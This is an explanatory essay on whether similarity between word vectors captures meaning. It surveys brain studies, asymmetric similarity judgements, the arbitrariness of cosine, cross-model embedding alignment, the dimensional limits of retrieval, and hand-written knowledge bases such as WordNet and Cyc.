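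The researchers then tested whether the step from one word to its partner, such as from "boy" to "girl", pointed in a consistent direction across similar pairs. It did for fifteen kinds of analogy, including gender, number and antonymy. They also found parallelograms in all three regions. For pronouns, the order of the steps made no difference, so going from "I" to "we" to "us" would lead to the same place as going from "I" to "me" to "us". The neurons most involved in one kind of analogy were less involved in the others.

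Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models have a structure parallel to the brain's, and that their findings support a geometric basis for analogical reasoning. The similarity is evidence that vectors are a reasonable format for describing how brains represent words. But Korchinski and colleagues derived the same parallelograms from counts of how often words occur together, with no term for meaning. Brains and models may share the structure because both have learned the regularities of English. Several of the fifteen analogies are grammatical, such as plurals and verb endings.

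Related recordings suggest that the match extends beyond a single language. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* reports on a 2026 study of hippocampal neurons in four bilingual patients with epilepsy. Individual neurons responded differently to the same phrase in the two languages, but the overall pattern of relations among concepts stayed the same. The pattern resembled the one inside a multilingual language model, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*. The finding needs repeating because the study had only four patients.

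Other brain studies fit the vector-similarity account less well. *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, a talk at the University of Oxford, reported that activity in the hippocampus matched contextual vectors better than word2vec's static ones, and that this activity sometimes separated words with very similar meanings. Fu (2023) used brain scans to compare three descriptions of how words are related: co-occurrence, position in a network of words, and vectors from a neural network. In the anterior temporal lobe, a region linked to word meaning, only position in the word network explained activity that the other two could not.

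### Judgements that cosine does not fit

The cosine of two vectors is the same in either order, but people's judgements of similarity depend on the order. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky used 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent than the other. For every pair, most people preferred to say that the less prominent country was similar to the more prominent one. For instance, 66 of 69 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Other groups rated how similar the countries were, and their average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

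Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features:

s(a, b) = θ × shared − α × (only in a) − β × (only in b)

If people pay more attention to the first thing named, α is larger than β. Suppose that North Korea and China share 5 features, and that North Korea has 2 of its own while China has 6, because people know more about China. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2. De Deyne's comparison could not detect such a difference because it combined the ratings from both orders.

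Thomas Griffiths, Mark Steyvers and Joshua Tenenbaum found a different mismatch in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007), using data on which words people think of when they read another word. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but hardly ever "asteroid" with "buckle". Cosine similarity restricts such patterns. If the first two pairs each have a cosine of 0.8, the third must have one of at least 0.28. Griffiths and colleagues proposed describing words by their probabilities of occurring in various topics, so that "belt" can belong to both astronomy and clothing without making "asteroid" and "buckle" similar.

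Contextual vectors ease this difficulty. Lake and Murphy tested BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. In "She swims toward the bank", the vector for "bank" had a cosine of 0.74 with "shore" and 0.48 with "treasury". In "She deposits it at the bank", the cosine was 0.51 with "shore" and 0.55 with "treasury". The vector was closer to the right word in both sentences, though only slightly in the second. GPT-2 did equally well with "bank", but it treated "lead" as an advantage even in "She lifted the lead".

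Vector similarity and human judgements disagree on antonyms for a different reason. "Hot" and "cold" occur in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors are close, but people following the SimLex-999 instructions score opposites as dissimilar. A high cosine therefore doesn't distinguish an opposite from a synonym, although the brain recordings and De Deyne's prompts suggest that information about opposition can still be available.

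### Lake and Murphy's five requirements

Lake and Murphy argue that even a perfect match with people's similarity ratings would not show that a model understands words as people do. They start from a 1973 study in which Lance Rips and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of mammals and turned the ratings into a map. Distances on the map predicted how quickly people could confirm, for example, that a bear is a mammal. But the map's two main dimensions seemed to be size and how predatory an animal is, which are not enough to identify a sheep in a field. The map reproduced judgements that people make using their knowledge of animals, but it did not contain most of that knowledge.

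Lake and Murphy accept that a vector with hundreds or thousands of numbers can hold far more than a two-dimensional map. They therefore ask whether a word's representation could support what people do with words, and they give five requirements. A theory of word meaning need not include cameras and hands, but its representations must be able to support seeing and acting if someone connects them to such devices. The failures in the last column come from models available around 2020.

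| A word's meaning should help someone to | Example | What an older model did |
|---|---|---|
| describe a scene or understand a description | "That knife is in the wrong place" | captioned a car with its bonnet open as a car with a suitcase on top |
| choose words to suit a desire, goal or plan | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter" | booked flights using stock sentences, or chatted fluently without a goal |
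| respond to instructions | "Pick up the knife carefully" | reached 0% of targets to the south-west after training on all other directions |
| combine concepts in new ways | "That's a real apartment dog" | matched people on 7 of 15 phrases |
| change beliefs because of what someone says | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals" | classed whales as mammals but "a whale" as a fish |

Most of these failures are weak evidence about current models. Many chatbots now accept images and can describe a photograph in detail. Lake and Murphy's harder test used pictures of animals sheltering under leaves or flowers. An image classifier failed to recognise the leaves and flowers as makeshift umbrellas, giving "umbrella" a median rank of 181 among its 1,000 labels. That classifier could only match pictures to labels, whereas a current chatbot can answer a question about what the leaf is for. Models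 that take images should largely be able to meet the first requirement, but it is still fair to object that word vectors made from text alone do not.

Post-training has made language models better at following instructions. When asked to pick up a knife, GPT-2 continued the text with advice to put it in a pocket. Chatbots now follow long instructions and can operate other software. But carrying out "pick up the knife carefully" still requires a robot and a model that can control the robot's grip, which most chatbots do not have.

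The test of combinations used phrases with typical properties that do not come from either word alone. People say that empty stores typically lose money, although neither stores nor empty things generally do. GPT-2 rated losing money as more typical of regular stores than of empty ones, and it rated new saws as rustier than ancient ones. Lake and Murphy expected larger models to improve, partly because phrases such as "sliced apples" are common in training text. Current chatbots can also explain newly invented phrases such as "cactus pig". A convincing test would now need answers that people agree on and combinations that are absent from the training text.

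The requirement about beliefs has two parts: consistency and learning from what someone says. When Lake and Murphy asked BERT and GPT-2 to classify 31 animals, BERT gave conflicting answers to the singular and plural forms of the same question 51.6% of the time, and GPT-2 did so 35.5% of the time. Current models are far more consistent on such simple facts. As for learning, if a user mentions that the car is on the street, a chatbot can use that fact for the rest of the conversation. But its weights stay the same, so it won't have the information in a new conversation unless the program has saved the text and supplies it again. A person who hears the same sentence can remember it the next morning without writing it down.

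Goals are the hardest requirement to assess. A chatbot can choose words that serve a user's aim, such as finding a cheap flight, and keep to that aim over many steps. But Lake and Murphy require words to express the speaker's own thoughts and desires. Similarity scores don't help decide whether a trained tendency to pursue an assigned aim counts as having a goal, because that depends on what else a goal requires.

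### What a correlation measures

A correlation also depends on which words the researchers include. In this invented example, people and a model rate how similar other words are to "apple":

| | pear | plum | grape | hammer | justice | knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model | 7 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation over all six words is 0.92, because the model separates fruit from everything else, but it is only −0.5 among the three fruits and among the other three words. De Deyne criticises common tests for mixing very similar pairs with very dissimilar ones in this way. When Han and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with people inside single categories, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.60 for thirteen categories, including birds, tools and vegetables, and higher only for mammals, vehicles and weapons. A model can rate a robin as more like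 a sparrow than like a spanner and still differ from people about which birds are most alike.

High scores can also come from shortcuts. Lake and Murphy describe work by Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger (2020), who tested how well models judge the similarity of two-word phrases. The models did well, but much of their success came from the similarity of the individual words. When Yu and Ettinger removed that cue, performance fell sharply, which suggests that the models had barely combined the words.

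Similarity scores rule out the sceptical claim that patterns of word use have little to do with what people mean. An unrelated set of numbers would not correlate with people's choices at 0.84, or even at word2vec's 0.52. But we cannot tell from the scores what process produced them. De Deyne's association network consists of a record of which words people think of after reading other words, and a rule for following chains of associations. It understands nothing, yet it predicted people's choices for abstract triads slightly better than GPT-4 did.

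## What similarity between vectors leaves undecided

The match between cosines and human judgements shows that closeness carries information about meaning, but not that closeness is all there is to meaning. We can disprove that stronger claim by finding a case where the meaning changes but every similarity stays the same, or where only the similarities change.

### Same predictions, different cosines

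Suppose a model gives two words the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and makes its predictions, as word2vec does, by taking dot products with context vectors. An engineer then triples the first number in each word vector and divides the first number in the context vector by 3:

| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| word A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| word B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| context | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
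| A · context | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B · context | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| cosine of A and B | 0 | 0.8 |

Both predictions are unchanged, as they would be for any other context treated in the same way. But two words that had nothing in common are now close neighbours.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that this can happen in a family of simple linear models that recommend products. Whether it does depends on how training penalizes large numbers, which is usually done to discourage a model from fitting accidents in its data. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of vectors, rescaling doesn't affect it, and infinitely many solutions are equally good. When the vectors are as long as the list of products, one of these solutions gives every pair of different products a cosine of exactly 0. If the penalty applies to each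 table separately, rescaling can change it, and the cosines are unique. In the example above, rescaling raises the sum of all the squared entries from 4.45 to 20.13, so training would not treat the two versions as equally good. The paper leaves open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

Word2vec's equation allows the same rescaling, but the training procedure makes some solutions more likely than others. Each step takes a word vector and a context vector and adds to each the same multiple of the other. In any one position, the sum of the squared entries therefore grows by almost the same amount in both tables, so a lopsided solution like the one on the right is unlikely to arise from small starting values. Word2vec's cosines are not random, but they depend on how the program was built as well as on the text.

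Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar problems or worse ones. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements, even after allowing for words with several meanings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check on whether cosine is reliable for a given model. (Anisotropy means that the vectors are spread unevenly over the possible directions.) Steck and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's predictions for two items instead of their vectors, since rescaling does not change the predictions.

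An arbitrary number would not predict people's choices, which is the best reply to the charge that the cosine is arbitrary. But this reply makes the comparison with people the reason to trust the cosine, so the comparison has to be repeated for each new model.

### Every robin is a bird

Because cosine is symmetric, any rule that counts x as a kind of y when their cosine passes some threshold must accept both "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is a robin" or reject both, though only the first is true. The dot product and ordinary distance have the same problem because they are symmetric too. Tversky found that people's similarity ratings depend somewhat on order, but the asymmetry between "robin" and "bird" is logical, so averaging over raters won't remove it.

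A learned matrix solves the formal problem. Let "robin" be (1, 2) and "bird" be (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. Suppose a model scores "x is a y" by multiplying the second number of x by the first number of y:

- "a robin is a bird": 2 × 2 = 4
- "a bird is a robin": 1 × 1 = 1

This rule is a very small matrix, and the query and key matrices in attention work on the same principle. Researchers have also trained maps from the vector of a narrower concept to the vector of a broader one.

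The matrix in the example was invented to work. A real model has to learn its matrix from training data, and the cosine of 0.8 doesn't determine which matrix it will learn. Two models with the same cosine for every pair of words could therefore give different answers when asked whether birds are robins.

### The neighbours of "man"

The vectors for "hot" and "cold" are close, and so are those for "dog" and "leash". The neighbours of a single word can be related to it in equally varied ways. Boleda lists the five nearest neighbours of "man" in one set of word vectors: "woman" (a counterpart of the opposite sex), "gentleman" (a near-synonym with a social overtone), "gray-haired" (a description that fits some men), "boy" (a younger male) and "person" (a broader category). Replacing "man" with each of these in "The man in the lift is my uncle" would produce some odd sentences, and the cosines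 don't show which neighbours would produce them.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, reply that a cosine need not remain a single number. They use independent component analysis, a method that looks for axes along which the vectors vary independently of one another. Many of these axes make sense to a human reader, and most words have values near 0 on most of them. The cosine is then a sum with one term for each axis. Some invented vectors of length 1 show what this adds:

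| | human | male | cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| woman | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| bull | 0 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

"Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, where the 0.64 comes from both being human and the −0.36 from their difference in sex. "Man" and "bull" have the same cosine, but the separate terms show that all of it comes from the "male" axis, because sex is all they share.

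That helps a lot with opposites. It helps less with parts and wholes, since "wheel" and "car" could both score high on an axis for vehicles, and the scores wouldn't show which is part of which. Other operations on the same vectors can help, including the subtraction that leads from "king" to "queen". Transformers also have many attention heads, which are calculations that run in parallel within a layer. Millière and Buckner note that different heads can specialise in different relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject.

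### Dog bites man

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words. With static vectors, the cosines between the words are the same for both sentences, and so is the sum of the vectors, even though the sentences describe different events.

The sentences differ in their truth conditions, the circumstances in which each would be true. It is not obvious how similarity between words could supply these conditions. The vectors for "dog" and "bites" are equally close whether or not any dog bites anyone. Comparing whole sentences doesn't settle the matter either. "The dog bit the man" and "the dog never bit the man" are similar in most respects, since they are about the same animal, person and act, but they cannot both be true of the same dog and man.

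A transformer's vectors are contextual. It receives each token's position, so its vector for "dog" can differ according to whether the dog bites or gets bitten. There is also good evidence that models use sentence structure. One test described by Millière and Buckner gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". The nearest noun is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the closest noun would prefer "is". Modern models are sensitive to the real subject in this and many other constructions. In a 2025 experiment, models trained only on sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, which suggests that this ability isn't just a shortcut learned from hugely varied training text.

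Making nouns and verbs agree is quite different from knowing what would make a sentence true. A better test would give the model "The dog bit the man" and ask who needs a bandage, or whether the man's teeth are relevant. It would also use unfamiliar animals and verbs, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. A model that answers such questions reliably has all or much of the sentence's conceptual role, meaning the inferences that link it to other sentences, but it may still have no way to find out whether any dog has bitten any man.

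### Turning the whole space

Suppose the vector for "dog" is (3, 1) and the vector for "cat" is (2, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), and their cosine similarity is still 0.99. Likewise, rotating the vectors for a whole vocabulary in thousands of dimensions can change every number in them without changing any of the similarities.

If engineers train the same model twice on the same text from different random starting values, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but a simple transformation maps one set of vectors onto the other. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) conclude in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the information in a vector is relational, so a vector has no semantic information without the others.

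If so, similarities alone do not link any point to a thing in the world. Similarly, a surveyor could use a table of distances between fifty unnamed French towns to draw a map, possibly rotated or mirrored, but the table would not show which dot was Lyon.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, weaken the argument a little. A cloud of word vectors has a distinctive shape, which can be used to find the same axes again after any rotation. They report that these axes stay consistent across languages and training methods, and even between words and images. So the choice of axes is less arbitrary than the rotation suggests. But the method doesn't label the axes, so a person has to look at the words along one to see that it concerns, say, animals.

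### Matching spaces without labels

With an atlas, the surveyor could find Lyon by looking for the one town at the right distances from all the others. Similarly, we could match one vector space to another using only the pattern of similarities in each. This works only if the patterns are distinctive and separately trained models arrive at nearly the same patterns.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. The researchers attribute this to convergence on a shared statistical model of reality. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) infers that the cosine similarity of "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" should depend little on which model computes it. If this held generally, the arbitrariness that Steck and colleagues found would matter much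 less in practice.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, put the idea to a demanding test. They took models that turn a passage of text into one vector, gave two of them different sets of a million passages, and trained a program called vec2vec to translate vectors from one model's space into the other's. The program never saw the same passage in both spaces. Its training penalised a translation in several ways:

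- if a second network could distinguish translated vectors from real ones
- if translating a vector there and back failed to return it to its starting point
- if the translated vectors had different similarities to one another from those typical of the target space

For new passages, the researchers checked whether the translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. It was in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. Some pairs of models shared an ancestor and already had compatible vectors, so the informative results come from pairs with different ancestry. For those, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while translated vectors still matched the correct target at least 82% of the time. For one such pair, accuracy fell from 91% to 0% when the researchers removed either the there-and-back penalty or the penalty on similarities.

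The method has weaknesses. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, accuracy was as low as 1% for some pairs of models. Accuracy never exceeded 35% when translating into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. It was 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, but 81% with 50,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. They also assumed that both spaces encoded English text.

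Matching words with pictures is closer to what reference requires. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that matched a language space to a vision space without paired examples and classified 51.1% of pictures correctly into ten categories, compared with 10% by chance. A few known pairs help a lot. In a simulation of early word learning, a program matched two new words with two new images by comparing their similarities to words and images that were already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% by guessing.

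These results are strong evidence against the view that a web of relations between words could fit any subject matter equally well, but they don't establish what the words refer to. Matching two text spaces with vec2vec is like finding that town 7 in one unlabelled table is town 12 in another, without being able to tell from either table which town is Lyon. When a program matches words with photographs, the link to real dogs comes from the cameras and from the researcher who put the two spaces side by side. A text-only chatbot has no second space to match. Even a perfect match for "kettle" would not determine which kettle someone means by "the kettle".

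*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical issue, the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state appears whenever a camera is pointed at a dog, but also when it is pointed at a fox at dusk. The state might represent dogs and be mistaken about the fox, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". The correlations are the same either way, so measuring them more accurately won't show which reading is right. That depends on some further fact, such as what the state is for.

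How far the convergence goes is also in doubt. *The Concept of Representation in ML* repeats a criticism from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the apparent agreement may be chance correlation, which is more likely in larger spaces. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that better models resemble one another more on only one measure, which compares lists of nearest neighbours. Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is shared structure but reject the inference that it reveals fundamental reality. A simpler explanation, it seems to me, is that all the data came from people with human senses and interests, living on one planet, and for words that may be all the explanation needed.

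### How many answers one vector can give

Search requires more of similarity scores than listing neighbours does. A search program usually stores each document as one vector, turns the user's question into another, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. The number of dimensions in the vectors limits which sets of documents it can return. For example, if three documents lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the program returns two, a positive question vector returns 3 and 2, a negative one returns 1 and 2, and no question returns 1 and 3.

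With vectors of length 1 in three dimensions, five documents are enough to cause the same problem. The documents are the corners of a solid, and a question can rank two of them highest only if an edge joins them. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the theorem that no such solid with five or more corners has an edge between every pair.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a limit for any number of dimensions d. They required that every set of k documents be the answer to some question, and that relevant documents outscore all the others by at least 2γ. Questions with different answers must then lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives

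C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With a required gap of 0.2, returning any 2 of a million documents takes at least 12 dimensions, any 10 takes at least 52, and any 1,000 takes at least 3,296. The longest vectors in research use have about 4,096.

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see whether the limit matters. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what an imaginary person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Exactly two documents answer each question. Leading single-vector programs struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, was nearly perfect. However, its score on a small version of the test fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms.

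The theorem is sound, but it explains less of this failure than it seems to. Only 46 of the documents answer any question, and Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough to represent every pair of them. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, proved that if any positive gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents is acceptable, the dimension needed depends on k and not on the size of the collection. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that five dimensions are enough to return any two documents, but for 46 documents the gap that their analysis guarantees is only about 0.00000002, so very slight noise could make the results wrong. They also show that the number of dimensions needed for the widest possible gaps grows only with the logarithm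 of the collection's size.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the difficulty more directly to how programs learn to turn questions into vectors. For 20 sets of search questions, they kept the document vectors fixed and calculated the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all the sets, these ideal vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The vectors that trained programs produced for new questions rarely retrieved more than half. After extra training on LIMIT, one large model answered its training questions perfectly but scored only 6.8% on new ones, even though it had seen every relevant document.

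Some tasks are too hard for the one-vector format itself. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed a family of tasks in which a single vector must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a modest set of vectors per document is enough.

### Limits of the measure and limits of the model

Weller and colleagues also gave the 46 relevant documents and all 1,000 questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025. It answered every question correctly in one pass, while the best single-vector program found fewer than 60% of the correct documents with its top two results. Gemini also represents words as vectors, but its attention layers can compare the words of a question with the words of every document, so it doesn't have to compress each document into one vector in advance.

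Several of the other counterexamples also apply only to the similarity measure. Rescaling the vectors changes their cosine without changing the model's predictions, so it misleads researchers who rely on the cosine but doesn't affect people who use the model. Symmetry and mixed relations refute the simple view that meaning is just closeness between vectors, but they don't limit a network that passes its vectors through learned matrices. We have to test a given network to find out whether it has learned to distinguish robins from birds, or the biter from the bitten, because we can't learn this from a proof about cosines.

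The rotation argument also applies to a model's internal vectors. An engineer could rotate all of them, adjust the weights to match, and get the same text out. The vocabulary ties the vector for "kettle" to a string of letters, because the program looks up that vector when the token "kettle" comes in. A text-only model takes in strings and produces strings, and adding more matrices in between does not change that.

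Lake and Murphy point out that a warning about a car is useless if the listener looks for blueberries instead. They say the word "car" activates a concept that includes what cars look like and where they drive, and that people connect this concept to an approaching vehicle through sight and movement. A camera might give a model such a connection. A model trained only on text would have to get one from the people who wrote the text, if that is possible.

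## Hierarchies of concepts written by hand

A cosine cannot record that every robin is a bird but only some birds are robins. Long before language models, researchers entered such facts into computers by hand, as links between named concepts. People choose every entry in such a system and can read them all. If understanding a word means drawing the right inferences from it, a hand-written hierarchy ought to do well at it.

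### Canaries have skin

In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian was building a program to understand text, and he had to fit a lot of knowledge into little memory. He attached each fact to the most general concept it applied to. In 1969 he and the psychologist Allan Collins proposed that human memory works in the same way. Part of such a network might look like this:

| concept | is a | facts stored with it |
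|---|---|---|
| animal | | has skin, breathes |
| bird | animal | has wings, can fly |
| canary | bird | can sing |
| penguin | bird | cannot fly |

The row for "canary" has no entry for skin, so to find out whether a canary has skin, the program goes up from "canary" to "bird" and then to "animal", where it finds the fact. The row for "penguin" contains the exception "cannot fly". Because the search starts at the bottom, the program reaches this exception before it gets to "can fly".

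If people search their memories like this, each extra level should take extra time. Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences and timed how long they took to press a button for true or false. Each level added about 75 milliseconds, according to Baylor University's *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*. At that rate, confirming that a canary has skin should take about 150 milliseconds longer than confirming that it can sing.

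But times also differ between sentences that cross the same number of links. People confirm that a sparrow is a bird faster than they confirm that a hawk is one. Gruenenfelder (2020) describes this typicality effect in *Coordinate Relations in Semantic Memory*. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis note that people can reliably rate how good an example of a category something is, and that these ratings predict performance on several tasks. A plain "is a" link is either present or absent, so it can't represent such a rating. People also don't always accept what a chain of links implies. Someone might agree that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, yet deny that a car seat is furniture.

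According to a rival theory, people compare features. To decide whether an Airedale is an animal, they check whether it has the features that animals share, so typical examples are easy and the number of levels doesn't matter. Familiar words made it hard to choose between the theories, because many people have memorised that whales are mammals. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, therefore taught people invented categories. When people memorised only sentences such as "All PIMs are BOTs", they took 3.3 seconds to confirm a link they had learned, 5.3 seconds to combine two links and 6.9 seconds to combine three. When they learned the categories' features, or saw the whole hierarchy drawn as a tree, the pattern reversed and the longest inferences were the fastest.

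Murphy and colleagues conclude that climbing a hierarchy is a slow fallback, useful for unfamiliar things. For example, when a friend mentions her new muffelet, an imaginary breed of dog, the listener can infer that it has four legs and may chew slippers. For familiar things, people seem to store the same fact in several places, because answering quickly matters more to them than saving memory.

### WordNet

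George Miller and colleagues at Princeton began work in 1985 on WordNet, a dictionary arranged by meaning. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms. "Board" belongs to both {board, plank} and {board, committee}, one for each meaning. The main link between noun synsets is "is a", as in "a maple is a tree" and "a tree is a plant". Synsets are linked this way if English speakers accept a sentence such as "a maple is a kind of tree". *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes the relation as transitive and asymmetrical, so "maple" inherits the features of "tree" and "plant", but they don't inherit features from "maple". The English version described in *WordNet Structure* (Bond, 2026) has 117,659 synsets, of which 82,115 are for nouns.

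The English words "is a" cover more than one relation, so these links can't all be treated as the same logical relation. Rex is a Dalmatian, and the Dalmatian is a breed, but Rex is not a breed. Rex is a member of the class of Dalmatians, and that class is a member of the set of breeds, but membership doesn't carry over from one link to the next. Inheritance works when every member of one class also belongs to another, as every Dalmatian is a dog. Kaplan and Schubert (2001), in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, sampled 200 links and judged that 37 of them expressed membership, as in "gold is a noble metal". They could make only a rough estimate of what share of WordNet's links would be true if a program read them strictly, because they often couldn't decide what an entry stood for. For example, they were unsure whether calmness is a kind of feeling.

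Some of these disputes would have remained even if the lexicographers had been more careful. American Scientist's *The Web of Words* points out that even "relative" has no single correct set of subdivisions. A lexicographer could first divide relatives into kinswomen and kinsmen, or into blood relatives and in-laws, and the choice would change where "mother-in-law" goes in the hierarchy.

### Cyc

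Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common knowledge that is rarely published. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. To find more, his staff looked for places in ordinary text where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. Cyc's staff would make this knowledge as general as possible, perhaps as "animals have heads", and then write it in a formal language called CycL.

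It would take about 50 million rules (10,000 × 9,999 / 2) to state separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. Cyc's developers instead gave it the biologists' classification and one general rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning with the question of whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It then combines rules: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is an important achievement, an achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. The result contradicts the assumption, so the program concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of rules is its explanation. Because people usually, but not always,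 love their children, the chain is a strong argument but not a proof.

Many facts hold only in some settings, so Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, about 10,000 of which have names. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars microtheory but not in the real-world one. Cyc also records a microtheory's shared assumptions once, so the entries for 2023 don't each have to begin with "in 2023".

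In principle, a single general method could do all of Cyc's reasoning, but it was far too slow. The team switched it off after more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them works out a list of every indirect location in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc's engineers gave up on storing each fact only once, and people also seem to store some facts more than once.

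By 2023 Cyc contained tens of millions of statements, which had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years to write by hand. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million rules and the cost at $200 million, or nearly $7 a rule. Larger teams generally got less done than smaller ones.

### Can a penguin fly?

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, write the standard example as a rule with an exception. With three ordinary rules added, it reads:

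1. X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is an exception.
2. X is an exception if X is a penguin.
3. Every penguin is a bird.
4. Every bird is an animal.
5. Every animal has skin.

Suppose the program is given only the fact that Pengu is a bird. It looks for evidence that Pengu is an exception, finds none, and concludes by rule 1 that Pengu flies. If it is then given the fact that Pengu is a penguin, rule 2 makes Pengu an exception, and the program withdraws its conclusion. In ordinary mathematics, adding a premise never invalidates a theorem, but everyday reasoning requires withdrawing conclusions in this way. Pengu still has skin, by rules 3, 4 and 5, because the exception applies only to flying.

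Withdrawing the argument that Pengu flies does not give the program an argument that Pengu doesn't fly. Tudor and colleagues use a separate rule to state that penguins do not fly.

Anyone can also check the steps of the reasoning. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. One rule is that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, and a more specific rule is that most people in Vitoria speak Basque there. The more specific rule takes precedence, so the conclusion is that Fred probably speaks Basque. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so the inference is unsound, but a reader who knows the city can see which rule to correct.

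The problems appear just as quickly. Unless someone lists the exceptions, the five rules imply that emus and canaries with broken wings can fly. A penguin in the hold of an aircraft flies in another sense of the word, which needs its own symbol. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example: a bottle contains wine and wine contains alcohol, but you can pour the wine out of the bottle and cannot pour the alcohol out of the wine. People usually work out which sense is meant from the context, but current formal theories have no similar way to do this. Facts also go out of date; even the rules of chess changed in 2014.

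### Should language models use such rules?

Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc and language models have opposite weaknesses. In 2023 ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Cyc could show its reasoning, but they admit that its coverage was patchy, its English was worse than a chatbot's and it was often too slow. They propose five ways to combine the two:

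- Cyc checks a model's statements and challenges false ones.
- Cyc generates millions of obvious truths for a model to train on, since hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe.
- A model translates English into CycL, which would speed up the writing of rules.
- Cyc works out further consequences of what a user and a model have said.
- Cyc supplies an explanation, with a source for each step.

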